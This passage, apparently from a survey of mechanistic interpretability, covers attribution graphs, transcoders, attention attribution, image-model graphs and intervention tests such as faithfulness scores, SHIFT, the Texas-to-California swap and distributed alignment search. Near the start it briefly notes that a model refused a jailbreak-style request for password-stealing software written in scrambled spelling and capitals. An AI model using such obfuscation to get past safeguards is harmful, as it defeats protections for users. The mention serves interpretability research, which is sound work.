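This made the strongest connections of a feature for naming games much easier to understand. But if one feature always prevents another from activating, they never occur together, so the formula sets their connection to zero and hides the most effective inhibition along with the irrelevant connections.

Error nodes also leave gaps in the graph. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one stops there. In one test by Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. The transcoder had probably been trained on little text of this kind, which makes the method least reliable on the unusual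 prompts that people use to get around a model's rules.

### Why attention looks where it does

Because attribution graphs treat attention weights as fixed, they leave out part of the mechanism on every prompt, and sometimes the most important part. For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". Its attribution graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to features that promote this name, but does not show why the attention heads attended to "Sally". Researchers had already explained this behaviour in simpler models by "induction heads", which attend to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current word. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can explain such behaviour less well than this earlier work did.

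A similar problem arises with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to features active on text following "(B)", but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Further investigation found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions indicated that they were important. How the model uses these features to direct attention is still partly conjecture.

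A possible solution is to split the attention score as well. Before a head turns its scores into weights, the score between two positions is the product of a query vector and a key vector. If features $i$ are active at the position that is attending and features $j$ at the position it may attend to, their contribution to the score is

$$\sum_{i,j} c_i\, c'_j\, (W_Q d_i)\cdot(W_K d_j),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. An analyst could then say that a head attends to "Sally" because a feature for "the current word is Aunt" matches one for "the previous word was Aunt".

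Each contribution now belongs to a pair of features, so the number of contributions grows quickly. If a hundred features are active at each position, one head has 10,000 contributions for a single pair of positions. Several heads may also produce an effect together, in which case explaining each head separately could be misleading. Ameisen and colleagues suggest training sparse models on attention layers to make the pairs easier to interpret.

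Public software did not yet include a solution in 2026. Draye and colleagues use fixed attention weights in their open-source CLT library and call attributing attention an important next step. They cite 2025 work on the subject by Kamath and colleagues and plan to adopt an approach from another 2025 paper by Draye and colleagues. Liu and Deng's calculation from the weights, described in the previous section, can identify features likely to affect attention in the next layer, but it does not by itself produce a graph for a prompt.

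### Graphs for image models

Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and process each patch as a token, so many of the same methods apply. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The CLTs explained about 85 to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs, depending on the model, dataset and selection rule. In one model, they were more accurate in the earliest layers and the last layer than in between.

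CLIP kept its accuracy when the CLT replaced the MLPs in the later layers, or when it replaced only the MLP outputs for a special summary token at every layer. This is a weaker result than keeping accuracy with the MLPs replaced for all tokens at every layer.

Chatzoudis and colleagues then measured contributions between whole layers, not individual features. With $r_{i \to j}$ for what the features of layer $i$ contribute to the reconstructed output $\hat y_j$ of layer $j$, the score for one token is

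$$\frac{r_{i \to j} \cdot \hat y_j}{\lVert \hat y_j \rVert^2},$$

which adds up to 1 over all source layers. If two layers contribute $(3, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, the output is $(4, 0)$ and the scores are 0.75 and 0.25. The parts that cancel do not count. For image patches, most of each output came from features in the same layer, whereas the summary token drew on features from many earlier layers. These scores show where information comes from, but not which visual properties it concerns.

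Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, built graphs of individual features in Gemma 3 4B. This model's vision encoder turns an image into 256 tokens, which the language part of the model processes together with text. They trained a transcoder for each of the 34 MLP layers in the language part. The vision encoder has no transcoders, so the graph begins with the encoder's output.

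In ordinary language models, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. Gemma 3 lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions, so Yang and colleagues adapted the graph to match. A graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one H100 processor. Computing how strongly its roughly 1,000 features responded to the examples in a dataset took another 20 processor-hours. Image tokens have no readable text, so the researchers used maps of the vision encoder's attention to see what image features responded to. These maps sometimes highlighted the wrong area or nothing useful.

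One graph suggests why the model may miscount a hand with six fingers. Features for hands strongly activate features for "five", while visual features for "six" receive no more support than those for unrelated numbers. In another example, an image of the sum 1 + 2 activated visual features for "3" in the middle layers. Yang and colleagues interpret this as arithmetic done partly with visual features, although they say it is hard to tell a feature that helps with the calculation from one that represents its result. The graphs also contained many near-identical visual features, which people had to group manually.

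Diffusion models create images by removing noise over several steps, so the same feature may play a different role at each step. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied FLUX.1 schnell, whose separate streams for image and text tokens exchange information through attention. They trained a transcoder for each stream and layer and gave each one the current denoising step as an extra input. Without this input, the text transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

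In a language model, the graph usually ends at an output token. Mazur and colleagues instead end it at one feature, at a given layer, position and denoising step. They trace the feature's score before the ReLU, so they can also explain why it stayed inactive. This addresses part of the problem of inactive features, provided that the analyst already knows which feature to examine. Edges can cross from the text stream to the image stream and back, so the analyst can trace how a word in the prompt affects part of the picture.

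A graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes, largely because the same features appear on many patches. Mazur and colleagues add the contributions of these copies together, which reduces the graph to about 1,000 nodes. This preserves the total, but opposing effects can cancel. If a feature contributes $+3$ from one patch and $-3$ from another, the combined edge is zero. Pruning then removes a little over half the remaining nodes and about 90% of the edges, a much smaller reduction than in the language graphs.

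The graphs reproduced an earlier finding that the prompt drives the early denoising steps and the emerging image drives the later ones. They cover 16 of the model's 57 transformer blocks, so they can show how the model forms an intermediate feature but omit most of the processing between that feature and the finished image.

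## Testing a graph by intervention

A sparse feature circuit or an attribution graph is a hypothesis about how a network produces an output. Researchers can test it by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. They can also change a few features and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

### How much of the behaviour a circuit preserves

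Let $m$ measure the behaviour, for example as the log-probability of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one. Marks and colleagues write $m(C)$ for its average over many sentences when every node outside the circuit $C$ has its average value. They compare this with $m(M)$ for the full network and with $m(\emptyset)$ for a network in which every node has its average value. The faithfulness score is

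$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

Suppose $m$ is 4.0 for the full network, 0.5 for the fully ablated network and 3.3 for the circuit. The score is then $(3.3 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) = 0.8$, so the circuit preserves 80% of the behaviour. Subtracting $m(\emptyset)$ excludes what the network can do without information about the particular sentence.

The score compares averages, so a circuit can score well and still fail on individual sentences. If the full network reaches 4.0 on each of two sentences, and the circuit reaches 6.6 on one and 0 on the other, the circuit's average is still 3.3 and its faithfulness 0.8, although it favours neither verb in the second sentence. The score can also exceed 1 if the circuit omits nodes that favour the incorrect verb.

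A circuit can have a perfect score even when a second mechanism outside it produces the same behavior. Suppose that either of two features is enough to produce the full preference. A circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, yet ablating that feature would change nothing. Marks and colleagues therefore also ablate the circuit and apply the same formula to the remaining nodes. They call this test completeness. The ideal result is 0, but in this example it would be 1.

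They applied both tests to four kinds of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using sentences that had not been used to find the circuits. Fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the behaviour, while preserving half of it with neurons took about 1,500. Ablating a few features eliminated the behaviour, but achieving the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds. The tests cover only layer 2 onwards, because nodes in earlier layers mostly respond to particular words and the test sentences contained different words.

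Some nodes are reconstruction errors, which nobody can interpret. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors in the residual stream, the model largely lost the behaviour, and adding more features could not fully restore it. Removing the errors in the attention and MLP layers did less harm. But the errors cannot produce the behaviour alone, since ablating a few features eliminated it even with all the errors left in place.

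The faithfulness score of 0.21 given earlier applies only to Marks and colleagues' 86-node circuit for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like". Even so, the score is hard to reconcile with their general result that fewer than 100 nodes preserve most of the behaviour. That result may describe an average over the four kinds of sentence, of which this is one of the more complicated. The two pathways they describe for these sentences account for about a fifth of the behaviour by this measure.

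A low score can also mean that the method picked the wrong nodes. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with a signal that passes the output's score backwards from layer to layer without losing any of it. On the same agreement task, this gave more faithful neuron circuits than integrated gradients, and also more faithful feature circuits when those circuits left out the attention and MLP errors.

### Scores that involve no ablation

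The completeness score of an attribution graph, introduced in the previous section, measures something else, and its ideal value is 1. If $B_v$ is the influence of node $v$ on the output and $r_v$ is the share of its input that comes from error nodes, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_v B_v\,(1 - r_v)}{\sum_v B_v}.$$

The stricter replacement score counts only paths without errors. Suppose a graph is a single chain from a token through two features to the output, and the two features and the output each get 20% of their input from an error. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is $0.8^3 = 0.51$.

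The example helps explain why the CLT and the separate transcoders in the previous section had almost equal completeness but very different replacement scores. Raising each completeness score to the power of the corresponding average path length gives 0.60 for the CLT and 0.40 for the separate transcoders, close to the reported replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the CLT's advantage comes mainly from its shorter paths.

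Because neither score involves an intervention, a graph could score well on both and still predict the effects of interventions badly.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

If the labels of a circuit's features are right, people should be able to use them to change the network's behaviour in a way they chose beforehand. Marks and colleagues tried this with a classifier that predicts from a short biography whether the person is a professor or a nurse. They trained it on Pythia-70M's activations, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession are perfectly correlated in this data, so the classifier could learn to use gender instead of profession.

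They then built a feature circuit for the classifier's output, which contained 67 features. A person looked at the texts that activated each feature and the tokens it affected, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession. For example, one feature was active on words about women in their biographies and promoted words like "husband" and "née". Ablating the 55 features is the main step of the method, which Marks and colleagues call SHIFT. They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

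| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Before the ablation, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender much more often than their profession. Afterward, they matched gender only slightly more often than chance. Shi and colleagues report that, in a control, ablating the same number of randomly chosen features left accuracy in the worst group at 24.4%, so the improvement came from the choice of features.

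Choosing features by human judgement also worked better than choosing them with the balanced data. Ablating the features a person had chosen raised accuracy in the worst group to 76.0%, compared with 62.9% for the 55 features with the largest effect on gender predictions. Ablating 55 neurons raised it to 41.5%, though this result is harder to compare because the experimenters set the neurons to their average values and the features to zero.

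The results for Gemma 2 2B were weaker. Ablating 43 of 46 features raised the worst group's accuracy from 18.2% to 50.0%, and retraining raised it to 92.9%. A separate classifier that measured how closely an activation matched 20 hand-picked keywords reached 86.7% without editing. Shi and colleagues note that the person judging the features knew the task, and that nobody compared SHIFT with a direction fitted to gender.

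SHIFT is good evidence that many of the labels were accurate enough to predict an effect on the output. It tests the circuit's nodes but not its edges, because the experimenters did not need to know how the gender features influence one another.

### Testing the edges

A local replacement model exactly reproduces the original network's activations on the prompt it was built for, so the two can differ only after an intervention. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the two respond to interventions. They measure it by changing a group of features in the original network and comparing the effects with the graph's edges.

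A CLT feature writes to many layers. If an experimenter changed its contribution at one layer, let the network recompute the next, and then changed the feature's contribution there too, the recomputed layer could already include the effect of the first change, and the experimenter would count it twice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore choose a range of layers, change the feature's contribution to every MLP output in that range, and let the network recompute only the later layers. They usually reverse the sign of the coefficient instead of setting it to zero, which makes the effect larger.

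On the "DAG" acronym prompt from the previous section, reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. The features for "DA" weakened when Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics". These results match the graph, but the test was somewhat favourable to it. For each group of features, the researchers chose the range of layers that lowered the output's score most. They also kept the attention weights at their recorded values, as the graph does, so the test could not detect effects caused by changes in where the heads attend.

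Addition shows more clearly how precise the predictions are. For $36 + 59$, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Reversing the features for the final 6 suppressed the last-digit path and left the size mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had computed the last digit from $9 + 9$. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which part of the answer would change, but this simple reading of it did not reliably predict the new digit. Ameisen and colleagues report that their experiments generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

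### Replacing Texas with California

The best-known test of an attribution graph comes from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses it as the standard test that an explanation should pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Texas became active before the answer, which suggests that the model first identified the state and then its capital.

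The model might instead have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, with the Texas features active but unimportant. If so, replacing them with features for another state should have little effect on the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features, and the original model answered "Sacramento".

The new answer is more informative than the loss of the old one, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from outputting "Austin", but few would make it output the capital of the inserted state. The result shows that the later layers can use the information in these features to choose a capital, and makes it unlikely that the model relied only on a direct association with Dallas. Šekrst and Geld stress that the check is partly independent of the transcoder, because the original model produces the answer. If the transcoder had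 misrepresented the computation, its predictions would tend to fail in the original model.

The independence is only partial, since the edited features still belong to the transcoder. They may combine or divide the network's own variables in ways that don't affect this answer. For example, the California features might include a component that directly promotes "Sacramento". Inserting them would then produce the right answer even if the model had no separate step for finding a capital. Asking for the state's largest city with the same features in place would help distinguish these cases, because directly promoting "Sacramento" would then give the wrong answer.

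The edit could also act through an unused number, as the earlier patch did, so the swap is weaker evidence about which variables the model used before the intervention.

### When an edit changes which features are active

An attribution graph contains only the features that were active before the intervention, so it cannot represent the change if the intervention activates a new feature or switches off an old one. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens in TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ features with the largest scores.

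Take $k = 2$ and three features with scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. The first two are active, so the coefficients are $(5.0, 3.0, 0)$. Suppose an edit at the previous layer lowers the second score by 0.3 and leaves the others alone. The scores are now 5.0, 2.7 and 2.9, and the third feature replaces the second. The two ways of predicting the coefficients give

$$\text{original selection: } (5.0,\, 2.7,\, 0), \qquad \text{new selection: } (5.0,\, 0,\, 2.9).$$

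Li calls the distance a score must move before its feature enters or leaves the selection its margin. The second feature's margin is $3.0 - 2.9 = 0.1$, so a drop of 0.3 is enough to remove it. The standard graph keeps the original selection. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to all the scores and selects again:

$$\hat c^{\text{ standard}} = c + P\,\widehat{\Delta s}, \qquad \hat c^{\text{ margin}} = \mathrm{TopK}(s + \widehat{\Delta s}).$$

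Here $s$ and $c$ are the scores and coefficients before the edit, $\widehat{\Delta s}$ is the first-order estimate of how the scores change, and $P$ keeps only the features that were already active.

Li zeroed one feature at a time in five pairs of publicly available autoencoders, each pair covering two neighbouring layers of a small Pythia model. The edit changed the selection at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients, on average. The problem is much smaller for mild interventions. Reducing a coefficient by 10% instead of zeroing it changed the selection in 19 to 25% of cases.

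Li scored each prediction by its relative error, which is the length of the error divided by the length of the true change in the coefficients. Predicting no change gives a relative error of 1. In the example, the true change is $(0, -3.0, 2.9)$ and the standard graph predicts $(0, -0.3, 0)$, which gives a relative error of 0.95. On the main pair from Pythia-70M, the median relative error was 0.739 for the standard graph and 0.121 for the margin graph. The margin graph would be exact if the network between the two layers were linear along the edit, so its remaining error comes from the network's curvature.

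The margin graph predicted the coefficients better than the standard graph did, but when Li wrote the predicted coefficients back into the model, the margin graph was less accurate at predicting the effect on subject-verb agreement. Li found that the features entering and leaving change the decoded activation more than the model itself does.

To see how this can happen in the example, suppose the three directions are perpendicular and the encoder vectors equal the directions. A drop of 0.3 in the second score then means that the activation has moved by 0.3 along the second direction and not at all along the third. The standard graph predicts this movement exactly. The margin graph correctly predicts that one feature disappears and another appears, but decoding these changes gives a movement of length 4.2. In the real network, a change in the reconstruction error cancels most of this movement,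 so the autoencoder's description of the activation changes much more than the activation itself.

An edge can therefore be inaccurate for a feature but roughly accurate for the network, or the reverse. This is a practical version of the problem with the Dallas test. Li's figures apply to TopK autoencoders on small models. In two ReLU autoencoders, where coefficients grow smoothly from zero, the features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the change. The JumpReLU features in Anthropic's CLTs also jump when they cross their thresholds, but Li did not measure how often they do. For researchers who only want to know the effect of particular edits, rerunning the model was still faster than computing the margin graph.

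### Would other features have done as well?

A single successful swap does not show that the graph was needed to find the right features. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) repeated the Dallas test on a large scale with controls, using Gemma 2 2B and a public CLT with about 2.5 million features.

Birardi and Paulo first grouped the features automatically. For each graph, a language model wrote a few short prompts that mentioned the same concepts in different sentences. They then used a fixed rule to label each feature by where it was most active on these prompts. A feature that was always most active on "Texas" was named after that word, and a late feature that was most active on words like "is" just before "Austin" was labelled as promoting "Austin". To swap two states, they suppressed the features with labels from one state's graph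 and amplified the corresponding features from the other's. They let the attention weights respond to the edit, which makes their test stricter than Anthropic's in this respect.

One control used random features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer. The other used the most influential features in the graph and matched their total influence to that of the labelled features. A swap counted as successful if the continuation contained the first token of the new answer.

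| Question | Swaps | Labelled features | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The random control makes it very unlikely that just any edit of this size would redirect the answer. The poor results for the most influential features are more surprising, probably because many of these features have the same function in both graphs. For example, a feature for "capital" may strongly influence both "Austin" and "Sacramento", so swapping it would make little difference. If this is right, influence alone does not identify the variable that distinguishes one answer from another.

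The success rates warrant some caution because Birardi and Paulo counted the best of the seven possible combinations of labelled city, state and capital features for each pair. They also tried other strengths when the default failed, though they gave the controls the same kind of search. Some of the combinations include features that promote the new capital directly. Success with one of these shows that the labels are useful for control, but it does not confirm that the model normally identifies the state first.

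They could also compare automatic and human labels for one graph, the one for Dallas. The automatic groups contained 458 features, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A person had selected only 21 features, with a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. When the researchers tried to redirect the model to Austin from each of the other 49 states, they succeeded 40 times with the automatic labels, 38 times with the human labels and never with random features. The human labels covered only the Texas side of each swap. Even so, the success rates were almost the same despite the large difference in scores.

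Random features are a weak baseline because most of them have nothing to do with the prompt. Mazur and colleagues compared their graphs for image models with a stronger baseline, features that are active together with the target feature. Such features are easy to find without a graph, and an analyst might mistake them for causes. They tested a model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. With the same budget for each method, changing features from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing the co-active features.

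Mazur and colleagues report that intervening on the graph's features causes less damage than intervening on co-active features. They do not claim there that it corrects the colour more often. The result is still relevant evidence for the edges, because both sets of features are related to the target but only the graph's set comes from the calculated contributions. The result also appeared in the final image, after many layers that the graphs do not cover. Annotators judged the images without knowing which method had produced them.

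Mazur and colleagues formed their hypotheses by exploring about 2,000 features and 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested something to test, whether or not the test succeeded, which reduces the risk of selecting only successes. A second version of the FLUX model reproduced the colour result, and a model from another family showed an effect in the same direction. In both of these tests, only a vision-language model judged the images.

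### Whether a circuit is consistent and specific

A circuit for a task should contain roughly the same units on different inputs, and it should matter more for that task than for others. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured both properties in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic and science questions. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole MLP layers, and another from individual neurons. In both sets, the circuit for one input was the 10% of units with the highest estimated effects.

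They put a unit in the task's circuit $S$ if it appeared in at least half of the circuits for individual inputs. With $C_i$ for the circuit on input $i$ and $n$ inputs, consistency is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

If three inputs have the circuits $\{A, B\}$, $\{A, C\}$ and $\{A, D\}$, only $A$ is in the task's circuit, and the consistency is 0.5. With integrated gradients, the median consistency was 88.6% for heads and layers but only 3.9% for neurons. With relevance patching, the method from *RelP*, the medians were 78.4% and 4.5%.

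Li and Subramani measured specificity by comparing how much accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit with how much it lost, on average, when they ablated the circuits of the five other tasks. For circuits of heads and layers, the difference was 0.7 percentage points with integrated gradients and 5.4 with relevance patching, so ablating another task's circuit did almost as much harm as ablating the task's own. Circuits of neurons were much more specific.

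The high consistency of the larger units is less impressive given what the circuits contain. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers and 208 attention heads, so 10% of its units is about 23. In the two Gemma 2 models, the circuits found with integrated gradients consisted almost entirely of MLP layers (93.5% and 98.5%). A circuit of that size and makeup must include most of the model's MLP layers, whatever the task. It will be consistent and important, because the model can perform few tasks without most of its MLP layers, but it explains little about addition in particular.

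Comparing a circuit with random units does not reveal this problem. Li and Subramani also ablated random sets with the same number of heads and MLP layers, or the same number of neurons, and ablating the task circuits usually did more damage. But a unit can be more important than a random one because it is necessary for every task. Testing for that requires ablating the circuits of other tasks as a control.

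The choice of method also changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. For heads and layers, the circuits that integrated gradients and relevance patching found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where overlap is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

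Li and Subramani found preliminary evidence that features do not combine the consistency of large units with the specificity of neurons. This fits the earlier example of the "during" prompts, which had no active feature in common. A graph may therefore pass every intervention test on its own prompt and still include features that the model does not use on another prompt of the same kind.

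## Testing what a feature represents by swapping it between inputs

A single successful swap, such as the one from Texas to California, can have several explanations. To test whether part of a network represents a variable such as a city's country, researchers state in advance which outputs should change and which should stay the same, then run the swap on many pairs of inputs.

### Comparing the network with a simpler model

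Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction, the framework for such tests, in a series of papers from 2020 on. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, applies it to language models. The experimenter first writes down a small causal model of how the network might solve a task, with a few named variables, and then matches each variable with part of an activation. That part may be some of the activation's entries, a group of autoencoder features, or a subspace (all combinations of a few directions).

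The test itself is an interchange intervention, which is patching applied to a hypothesised variable. It needs a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. The experimenter runs the causal model $\mathcal{H}$ on $b$ but fixes the variable $X$ at the value it has on $s$. In the network $\mathcal{N}$, the matching part $\Pi$ of the activation gets the value recorded on $s$. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of the $N$ pairs on which the two outputs agree:

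$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(s)}(b)\,\big].$$

A causal model can add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The carry is 1 for $17 + 25$ and 0 for $30 + 47$. If we fix the carry at 0 while the model adds $17 + 25$, it returns 32 instead of 42. If a network adds the same way, it should also return 32 for $17 + 25$ when we swap in the value its carry feature has on $30 + 47$.

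Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, made the test stricter by also requiring that a swap leave related facts alone. Their dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. For cities, the causal model stores the country and the continent as separate variables, and the question determines which one it returns. With Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source, it predicts these answers about Paris:

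| Question | No swap | Country swapped | Continent swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is it in? | France | Japan | France |
| Which continent is it on? | Europe | Europe | Asia |

After the country swap, the network should place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. No real city fits that description, so the network can give both answers only if it stores the two facts separately. If it worked out the continent from the country, the continent would change to Asia and the causal model would be wrong.

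Huang and colleagues call the share of correct changes Cause and the share of correctly unchanged answers Iso. Their main score is the average of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

A method that swaps everything can get a perfect Cause score and an Iso score of zero, for an overall score of 50%. A method that changes nothing also scores at least 50% if the network originally answered correctly. A score near 50% is therefore no evidence that the method has separated the variables.

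### Learning which part to swap

Geiger and colleagues also introduced distributed alignment search, or DAS, which learns a subspace for a variable that the experimenter has named. It starts with $k$ random perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix $Q$. With $a_b$ and $a_s$ for the activations on the base and the source, the swap gives

$$\tilde a = a_b + QQ^\top (a_s - a_b).$$

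The component inside the subspace now comes from the source, and everything else still comes from the base. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and rotates the directions until the network gives the answers that the causal model predicts. The loss is usually the cross-entropy on those answers.

This loss rewards changing the named variable but does not penalise changing others. In Llama 2 7B, a subspace that Huang and colleagues trained to swap a city's continent also changed its time zone in 62% of cases. They therefore added a second loss term to keep the other attributes unchanged, and called the new version multi-task DAS. It separated continent and time zone much better, but it could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude. The other four supervised methods they tried could not separate these pairs either, so the model may not store them in separate subspaces.

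### How autoencoder features compare

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with SAE features and with what they call neurons, which here means single entries of the residual stream. They tested each method on entities it had not been trained on, and separately on new prompts:

| What they swapped in Llama 2 7B | Disentangle, new entities | Disentangle, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
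| SAE features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS subspace | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS subspace | 60.1% | 65.6% |

By this measure, swapping SAE features did slightly worse than doing nothing. But the test put the autoencoder at a disadvantage in two ways. The experimenters passed on only the decoder's output, so every swap also removed the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. They also chose the SAE features with a classifier that predicted the attribute from the coefficients, which selects for correlation, whereas they chose the neurons by training on the swaps themselves.

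Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, removed the second handicap. For neurons and SAE features alike, they trained a mask that decides which units take their value from the source. The test covered 40 cities with one-token names. Besides OpenAI's TopK autoencoder and an ordinary ReLU autoencoder, they included the two kinds that Braun and colleagues had trained end to end. The first two columns of numbers are for country swaps at layer 1, and the last two give the Disentangle score at each layer:

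| What they swapped in GPT-2 small | Country changed correctly | Continent kept | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 94% | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| OpenAI SAE (TopK) | 95% | 51% | 73% | 70% |
| Ordinary SAE (ReLU) | 49% | 36% | 43% | 64% |
| End-to-end SAE | 84% | 24% | 54% | 44% |
| End-to-end SAE with later layers | 86% | 33% | 59% | 44% |

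The best autoencoder only matched the neurons' score, and that score may reflect little separation between country and continent. For country swaps, the mask replaced 89% of the neurons, which changed the country in 96% of cases and kept the continent in 46%. For continent swaps, it replaced 12%, which kept the country in 97% of cases and gave the right continent in 48%. If a little under half of the city pairs share a continent, swapping every neuron in the first case and none in the second would give roughly the same results.

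Reconstruction error explains part of the autoencoders' poor results. When the layer 1 activation was passed through the ordinary SAE without any swap, GPT-2 lost about half of its knowledge of the cities, compared with only 5% for OpenAI's SAE. With the end-to-end SAE with later layers, the model lost almost all of that knowledge at layer 1 from reconstruction alone, yet country swaps through the same autoencoder gave the right country in 86% of cases. These two results are hard to reconcile.

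Mueller and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer models with the public GemmaScope and LlamaScope autoencoders, again training a mask for each set of units. Their tasks include the carry in addition and the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report two later entries to the benchmark. Both came from one team and extend DAS with non-linear steps during training, one with a tanh function and the other with a small MLP as well. These are the interchange intervention accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

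| What they swapped | Continent | Country | Answer position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 53% (62%) | 47% (53%) | 46% (68%) | 35% (45%) |
| SAE features | 64% (72%) | 50% (57%) | 58% (65%) | 38% (55%) |
| Neurons | 68% (80%) | 53% (59%) | 66% (73%) | 47% (58%) |
| DAS subspace | 75% (83%) | 58% (64%) | 77% (91%) | 54% (65%) |
| DAS with tanh | 84% (89%) | 70% (79%) | no entry | 53% (65%) |
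| DAS with MLP | 83% (89%) | 70% (78%) | 81% (94%) | no entry |

SAE features did worse than neurons on all four variables. On Gemma 2 2B, the gap nearly disappeared for some variables in the best layer, but the features still had no clear advantage. For country and continent, half of the questions concern the other attributes, so an intervention with no effect would score about 50%. The SAE's 50% average for country is therefore not evidence that the intervention worked.

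### Why DAS has an advantage

DAS learns a subspace for the specific variable being tested, using examples of the same kind of swap it is later scored on, whereas an SAE learns its features before anyone chooses the variable. Chaudhary and Geiger therefore treat DAS as an upper reference for the autoencoders. Its success shows that a suitable linear subspace exists, and an SAE whose features spanned that subspace could do equally well.

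The comparison with neurons is fairer, because in the two later studies a mask selected from existing units, whether neurons or autoencoder features. The autoencoders' failure to beat neurons is more damaging, since they are meant to provide better variables. Reconstruction error may still limit their performance, and the network may not use some of the variables that people name. An SAE can also suggest a variable that nobody had thought of, whereas DAS needs a hypothesis to start from.

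DAS probably scored high in GPT-2 partly because the test was easy. Chaudhary and Geiger divided the pairs of cities at random, so the same cities could appear in both training and testing. In Huang and colleagues' test on new entities, DAS scored only 56.5%, although the model and the range of attributes also differed.

### A swap through a dormant pathway

The three-number network discussed earlier gave the predicted answer through a number that it never uses on natural inputs. Such an effect can appear even when swapping the whole activation doesn't change the output. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers, with the value $(0, 0)$ on the base and $(1, 0)$ on the source. The first number records some property, but the output depends only on the second, which never changes on ordinary inputs. Swapping the whole activation therefore leaves the output at 0.

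Now swap only the component along the direction halfway between the two axes, $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The edit adds

$$d\,\big(d \cdot (1, 0)\big) = (0.5,\ 0.5),$$

and the output rises to 0.5. The direction combines a disconnected part, which varies with the property but doesn't affect the output, with a dormant part, which affects the output but doesn't vary. The swap carries the signal from one to the other.

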